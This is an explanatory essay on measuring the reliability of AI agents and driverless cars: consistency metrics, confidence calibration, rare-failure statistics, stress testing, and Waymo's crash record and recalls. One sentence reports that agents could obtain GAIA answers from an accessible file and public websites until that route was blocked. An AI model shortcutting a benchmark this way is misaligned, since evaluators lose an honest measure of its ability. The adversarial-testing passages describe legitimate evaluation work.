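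Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much of the inconsistency comes from this randomness. Removing it made two small models more consistent and a third less so, and all three still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another. Rewriting the tasks to spell out what counted as success helped more, perhaps because an agent that has to guess what the user wants can guess differently each time. The rewrite raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45% to 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61% to 67%.

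### Four dimensions of reliability

Users need more from an agent than success every time under identical conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts four dimensions of reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. Its scores run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it measures | Score |
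|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs go the same way | Average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives small changes | Average of three ratios, each min(A_changed / A_normal, 1) |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations |

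For consistency, the outcome score is (2p − 1)², as in the example. The action score compares the mix and order of actions in each pair of runs. The resource score falls as time, cost and the number of calls vary more between runs.

In the robustness ratios, A is the average success rate. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. Because the ratio compares only averages, an agent could fail a different set of tasks after the change and still score 1. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues avoid this by separately counting the tasks an agent stops solving consistently and the tasks it starts solving consistently. Purely cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the number of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved consistently by 20.

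For predictability, c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score rewards both calibration and *discrimination*, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures. If the first agent in the example reported 100% on the eight tasks it completes and 0% on the two it fails, it would score 1. If it reported 80% on all ten, it would still be perfectly calibrated but would score only 0.84.

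The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, without safety.

### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent went through the following tests:

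- *Repetition.* It attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
- *Paraphrase.* GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments.
- *Faults.* Tool calls sometimes timed out, returned a server error or hit a usage limit.
- *Changed interfaces.* Fields had new names, times switched from "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and responses came in a different structure.
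- *Confidence.* After each task, the agent rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also read the record of each run for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

In the fault test, the software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but the agent had to deal with far fewer. According to the published pseudocode, the software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls ended in a fault that reached the agent.

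Some paraphrases may also have made a task easier. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work them out.

### Results for 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over that period while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

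The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, show where the agents differ.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
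| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.96 |

*Calibration* improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. It remained poor on τ-bench, where nearly all agents were far too confident.

*Discrimination* improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard had a discrimination score of only 0.54. Even on τ-bench, discrimination rarely reached a useful level. For most agents, accepting only the highest-confidence answers would have worked no better than picking answers at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

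An agent that defers when its confidence is low needs that confidence to distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures, so weak discrimination matters more than the calibration gains. The three most accurate agents on the dashboard, with accuracies of 79% to 80%, had predictability scores of 0.80 or 0.81. They would have scored at least 0.83 if they had reported their own average success rate as their confidence every time.

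*Sensitivity to paraphrase* varied more between recent models than sensitivity to faults or changed interfaces. Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to a small set of possible actions however the customer words it, whereas misreading a research question can lead the agent to run a different search.

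*Consistency* didn't reliably improve with model size, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a related pattern over ten runs of 19 tasks. Agents used tools in a fairly stable sequence (similarity of 0.87), but the inputs they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more (0.69).

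### Why the overall score leaves out safety

The safety score is 1 minus an agent's rate of rule violations times their severity, which is weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that causes a high-severity disaster in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that makes a low-severity error in 4% of tasks. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, the disasters would lower that score by 0.0025, which is less than the rounding on the dashboard.

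Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and don't let good results elsewhere offset any decline in it. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of these tests but sets a minimum for each before the runs begin and never combines them into one score. That seems better for high-stakes use, since strength in one dimension rarely makes up for a dangerous weakness in another.

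### Objections to the framework

The tests used only two general benchmarks, which cannot represent medicine or law, and ran each with a single harness. Rabanser and colleagues accept both limitations and plan to test other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The choice of harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 so much that the ranking of the agents could easily change with a different one.

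The benchmarks contained errors. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys, so the main results use only the other 26. On the cleaned set, accuracy rose, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Wrong answer keys affect predictability because they can make an agent look overconfident when it correctly says it solved a task. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from an accessible file and from public websites, and it blocked those routes for the final version.

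*A model judged safety.* A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, points out that nobody has established how reliable that model's judgments are. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and list human-validated measures as future work.

*Agents rated their own confidence.* The same review notes that these ratings are often poor and depend on how the question is phrased. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users of commercial models have no practical alternative, because those models don't expose their internal probabilities, and a second model or a trained predictor adds cost. The results therefore show what confidence information a typical user can get from the agent, which may be less than the model's internal activations could provide.

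The reviewer objects that the weights are arbitrary and asks whether some of the measures overlap, so that the total counts the same property twice. The reply is that users can choose their own weights or drop a measure, since varied behaviour is useful in a brainstorming tool, for example. That doesn't settle what the published total means. Predictability accounts for more than three-quarters of the 0.18 difference between the best and worst agents on the dashboard.

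The consistency formula also gives agents inflated scores when runs are few. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task should score 0.36, but over five runs its observed score averages 0.49, because the results of five runs are often more one-sided than the true rate. Even an agent whose success on each run is a coin toss averages 0.20. The team chose to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the underlying rate, so its scores aren't comparable with those from a test that uses a different number of runs.

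### Is reliability a by-product of capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable is enough to make them consistent only near 100% accuracy, which agents are far from on realistic tasks. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but at lower accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways, as in the example at the start.

Their own data give the objection some support, because the six most reliable agents on the dashboard are also the six most accurate. Part of this overlap comes from how the predictability score is calculated. An agent that always reports its average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.84 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

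Evidence from newer models is stronger. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran agents three times on problems that ask for the cause of a software failure. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of problems solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but cut the share solved on only some runs from 32–36% to 7–8%. In Tang and colleagues' real-time tests, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 was only about seven percentage points below its average success rate, so it succeeded every time on most of the tasks it could solve.

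Agents still give inconsistent results across runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data and decided whether returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data gave different answers 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra.

Training can also make an agent more consistent without greatly widening the range of tasks it can do. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five areas, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. In banking support, the trained model did better on 69 of the 104 tasks but worse on 28.

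So outcome consistency seems to follow capability more closely than the 15-model study suggests, but models' ability to recognise their own failures does not. The dashboard's newest models date from April and May 2026, so it can't show whether the stronger models released since then have improved on this.

### How many runs and how many tasks

Running the same tasks again cannot replace testing on more tasks. If a tester runs M tasks N times each, and the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work, the variance of the average success rate is

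(V + W/N) / M

V is the variance of the true success rate p between tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In the opening example, the first agent has V = 0.16 and W = 0, and the second has V = 0 and W = 0.16. The table gives the number of tasks needed to measure an 80% success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The middle column is for an agent halfway between the two.

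| Runs per task | Always or never solves a task | Halfway | Solves each task four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | 246 |
| 5 | 246 | 148 | 50 |
| 20 | 246 | 130 | 13 |

Treating repeated runs as separate tasks greatly understates the uncertainty in an agent's score. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. For the same reason, an 80% score on the 26 tasks of the cleaned τ-bench can have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, however many times the agent repeats them. With GAIA's 165 tasks, the margin is about 6 points.

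Comparing two agents on one fixed benchmark is easier, because both face the same tasks and only the variation between runs matters. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on the full set of 500 repairs could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. For a typical agent in their study, an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points requires 2 runs per agent. Detecting a 2-point improvement with the same probability requires 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement requires 36. Many published gains of 2 or 3 points are based on one run.

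Five runs of a single task establish very little about an agent's reliability. An agent that fails one time in five will still succeed in all five runs about a third of the time, and ruling out much rarer failures takes far more runs.

### Agents that change between runs

Both pass^k and the variance formula assume that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same. An agent that writes to an external memory after each run breaks both assumptions. Its outcome consistency may even rise if experience-following leads it to repeat a stored mistake.

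To measure consistency, a tester can restore the same copy of the memory before every run. The result applies only to that copy, so a second test should let the agent keep its memory through a long sequence of tasks, to see whether its success rate rises or its errors spread. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any change to a model, prompt, tool or skill can invalidate earlier evidence, so engineers should record the change and retest whatever it affects. They would treat each update an agent makes to itself as a new version. An agent that stores a lesson after every task would produce new versions faster than anyone could test them, so its operator would have to collect the updates and test them in batches before the agent uses them.

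## Estimating how often rare, severe failures will happen

An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five could still have a failure rate of 45%, because an agent with that rate would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. For the worst failures, such as killing somebody, ruling out a dangerous rate takes an enormous number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

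(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. With very few trials, the rule overestimates the bound (3/5 is 60%, while the exact bound for five runs is 45%). The 3 depends on the confidence level, and becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

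The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, which is only the highest rate that the trials have not ruled out. If one trial fails, the 3 in the bound becomes 4.7, and if two fail, it becomes 6.3.

### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to driverless cars when Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

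Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. Estimating a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles if the true rate equalled the human one. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before they release a car.

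Waymo's fleet has since reached that scale, driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### What a clean record assumes

The formula treats every mile as a repeat of the same trial. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this assumption "invariance of everything". The writer still finds the calculation useful because it exposes claims that rest on far too little driving. But nobody builds a car without other reasons to think it safe, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to those reasons.

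Suppose that design reviews and simulations leave engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it is 3. Driving without a death is more likely if the lower rate is correct, so after about 30 million miles without one, the engineers can be 95% sure of the lower rate. That is about a ninth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. The shorter distance depends entirely on the initial 90%, so if that figure was too optimistic, the 95% is too.

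Software updates break the assumption of identical trials. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks covers 32 million miles with each version. Even if nobody dies during those miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate. The operator can get a tighter bound by adding miles from earlier versions, but only if it assumes that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

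Waymo pools the miles from its software releases because dividing them would weaken the statistics, and it points out that recent miles make up most of the total. Pan and colleagues treat new software as a repair, after which someone has to check whether failures became rarer. They also want engineers to retest whatever a change affects.

*A change of conditions* has the same effect. Driving on dry city streets doesn't test how a car handles a closed ramp. If one mile in a million includes a closed ramp, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles has encountered about 271 of them. Even if it handled every one correctly, its true failure rate could still be 1.1% per ramp.

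### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments, so developers create them in simulation. *Importance sampling* lets them do this and still estimate the real failure rate. They simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then weight each run by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. Researchers use the same kind of weight to evaluate a treatment policy from the records of doctors who weren't following it.

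In this example, a work crew is hidden behind a bend at 1 in 10,000 ramps. The car hits a hidden crew 10% of the time and never hits a visible one, so the true collision rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and hides the crew in half of them.

| | Crew hidden | Crew visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Simulated probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
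| Expected failures in 1,000 runs | 50 | 0 |

The estimate is (50 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct. Its standard error is about 14% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise.

The method works only if the simulator reproduces the car's behaviour and the tester knows how common each condition is. If crews are really hidden at 1 ramp in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and adding more runs won't correct it.

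It can also miss a failure that nobody thought to simulate more often. Suppose the car always fails when low sun blinds its cameras, which happens at another 1 ramp in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 11 times the estimate. But there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 runs includes low sun, and the tester then reports the old figure with the same narrow margin of error.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

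*Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of other road users. It tries a sequence of disturbances, sees how close the car came to failing, and adjusts the next attempt. A sequence x₁, …, x_T that ends in a failure scores

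log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where each p is the probability of that disturbance given what came before. A sequence that does not end in failure receives a large penalty, usually smaller if the car came close.

At the ramp, the car might drive through if it misses the cones three times in a row. Each miss has a 1 in 100 chance, so that sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. The car might also drive through if a truck blocks its view (1 in 1,000) and it then misses the cones once (1 in 100). This sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so it scores higher and the search favours it. The engineers then have a specific and fairly plausible failure to fix.

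The search does not give a failure rate. If the car could also fail in 500 other ways, each with a probability of one in a million, these would add up to 1 in 2,000, 50 times the probability of the likeliest failure. The search also assumes that someone has listed the possible disturbances and given them realistic probabilities. It cannot find a failure caused by anything missing from the list. An unsuccessful search does not prove that no failure exists, because the program tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of disturbances.

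The definition of failure matters as much as the disturbances. A search that looks only for collisions would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Training the traffic to cause trouble

A search for failures can also use *learned adversarial traffic*, in which simulated drivers, cyclists or pedestrians are trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when the car under test fails. They can then respond to what the car does instead of following a fixed script. The adversaries that beat KataGo, a Go-playing program, were trained in much the same way.

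Without limits, a simulated driver trained to cause crashes soon learns to ram the car, and those crashes don't test the car's judgement. Designers therefore penalise behaviour that real drivers rarely show, or count only crashes that a competent driver could have avoided. They can also combine the training with importance sampling, weighting each crash by how likely real traffic is to behave that way. The estimate then depends on having a good model of ordinary drivers, including how they react to a driverless car.

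The method cannot find failures that do not depend on other road users, such as those caused by deep water on the road or an outdated closure on the map. A car that copes with one set of adversaries may also fail against newly trained ones, as KataGo did.

OpenAI's 2026 auditor agents apply a similar idea to language-model agents by altering a task and adapting to the model's response. Pan and colleagues group such tests with accelerated testing, an older engineering practice in which a manufacturer wears out a part quickly by running it harder or hotter than normal. For an AI system, the equivalents are more frequent use, adversarial or corrupted inputs, and harsher surroundings. An auditor that makes a model fail in half of its attempts has found something to repair, but the 50% is not an estimate of how often the model will fail in normal use.

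### Generating scenarios

Developers can also build new situations from records or with a generative model. The simplest method is to reconstruct real crashes. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Reconstruction assumes that the other road users would have behaved as they did in the real crash, even after the software did something different. It also covers only the mistakes people make, and a driverless car may have faults that no collection of human crashes would reveal.

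A generative model can produce traffic or sensor data for scenes that no car has recorded, such as a flooded freeway. A tester who uses this data assumes that the network under test reacts to generated images as it would to real ones, and that the water, tyres and other vehicles follow realistic physics. A model trained on ordinary traffic also tends to produce ordinary traffic unless someone asks for a particular hazard.

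If a car fails 10 of 1,000 generated scenes, that 1% depends on which scenes the generator produced, so it shouldn't be treated as the car's failure rate. To turn it into a rate per mile, the tester has to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, and nobody has good figures for the rarest kinds.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless miles, and it compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The count includes every injury crash, whoever was at fault.

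The human figure comes from police records and traffic counts for the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and that difference is large even without assuming that crashes are missing from the records.

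The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported to the government from 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even tiny bumps, so the researchers judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared the Waymo crashes among those with police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles in the same places and years.

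| Comparison | Waymo's miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any injury | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: airbag inflated in any vehicle | 271 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
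| Teoh and colleagues: any injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

The two injury comparisons agree closely, although Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported human crashes. Their injury figure is based on only 14 Waymo crashes, but even the smallest reduction in its 95% confidence interval is 68%. The check is not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. No rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo was the only one whose figures the researchers could use.

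Some of the difference arises because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain the lower rate of all reportable crashes. Human drivers also include people who are drunk or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe".

The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

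The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes on ordinary city streets is therefore strong, but neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo leaves them out because it has driven few freeway miles, and its cars drove no driverless freeway miles during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied.

### School buses, floodwater and construction zones

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Waymo filed three recalls over behaviour that these crash figures barely reflect. The recalls changed software or operating limits, so no cars had to go to a workshop.

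American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses but sometimes drove on too early. The software has a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This rule did not cause the problem until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved on.

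Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority. A developer would have had no warning of the fault from a long clean record with earlier versions, because the August update introduced it.

Waymo's software fix may not have worked. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after the fix. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations the regulator is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

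*Flooded roads.* On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. A novelty detector would not have fixed this, because the car had already recognised the hazard. The filing lists this one event and covers 3,791 cars. When it filed, Waymo was using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, and was still working on a permanent remedy.

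The NHTSA filing that describes Waymo cars passing ramp-closure signs lists 13 incursions into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into closed lanes. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving and, from 16 June, updated the 3,871 affected cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Freeway service began to return on 25 June.

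### The freeway ban

On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a construction zone, this time on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

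Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filings list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and they cover 4,488 cars. The remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall followed a crash in May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward while the instruction to stop still applied and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its software for this case on 6 November.

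### How both records can be true

An average over common conditions can hide a very high risk in a rare one. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. A driverless car has 0.6 on ordinary roads but 400 in closed construction zones, where it is 100 times as dangerous as a person. If such zones make up 1 mile in 10,000, its average is

0.9999 × 0.6 + 0.0001 × 400 ≈ 0.64

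In a hypothetical example, a Waymo car has 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but would have 85% fewer if it were as safe in construction zones as elsewhere. Even several hundred million miles of driving would not be enough to detect that difference in the total. Waymo's real risk in construction zones is unknown.

The separation is even greater in Waymo's case, because the published comparison leaves out freeways and an incursion that injures nobody would not count as an injury crash on any road. Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a collision or injury. With no harm in 11 incidents, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 24% on the chance of harm per incident. The true bound is probably higher, because several of the cars entered together and their outcomes were not independent.

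Cars that share software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Seven of them entered closed lanes on one day in May. A flaw in a fleet can send one car after another towards the same road crew, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones is usually the only one to do so. The San Francisco power outage similarly caused many requests for help at once.

### What Waymo and its critics make of it

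Waymo presents the recalls as a normal part of improving its cars. A spokesperson calls them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The company described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

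Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, makes the related argument in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by a single viral video.

California's DMV told CBS News that Waymo's construction zone problems recurred in November after corrective action for similar incidents in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The Austin school district similarly complained that updates to fix how the taxis pass school buses were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations about the crash data, which come only from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

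Adkins is right about ordinary crashes, where data are plentiful and one video shouldn't change anyone's mind. His argument is weaker for construction zones, because the millions of miles include few relevant trials there, and a dozen incursions with a similar cause are some of the best evidence available. The incursions are also hard to call "isolated" when there were 13 in spring and 11 in autumn.

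But the critics cannot show that the June repair achieved nothing, because the published counts don't include how many closed lanes the cars encountered. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, so its cars may have met many more closed lanes in autumn than in spring. Thirteen failures in 100 encounters would be much more alarming than 13 in 100,000. Pan and colleagues recommend that companies publish how much each system is used alongside its failures. Without usage figures, they recommend that analysts use incident reports to study causes, not to calculate rates.

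Before each release, Waymo uses a set of tests and safety arguments to decide whether a car is safe enough. It says its crash comparison is not meant for that decision. The August 2025 software introduced the school-bus fault despite this pre-release process, and the June 2026 repair did not stop cars from entering closed lanes. The crash record cannot make up for gaps in those tests, since it covers different roads and a different kind of failure.

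California's restriction fits this evidence fairly well. It allows Waymo's cars on city streets, where their record is strong, but bans them from freeways, where service in California began only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. For the ban to be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

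The regulator has not published a numerical target. If it wanted 95% confidence that cars running the repaired software enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a single incursion. Waymo can collect some of these on real freeways, where it is still testing with trained staff behind the wheel. Staff can take over before a car reaches the cones, but Waymo would have to count each takeover that prevented an incursion as a failure.
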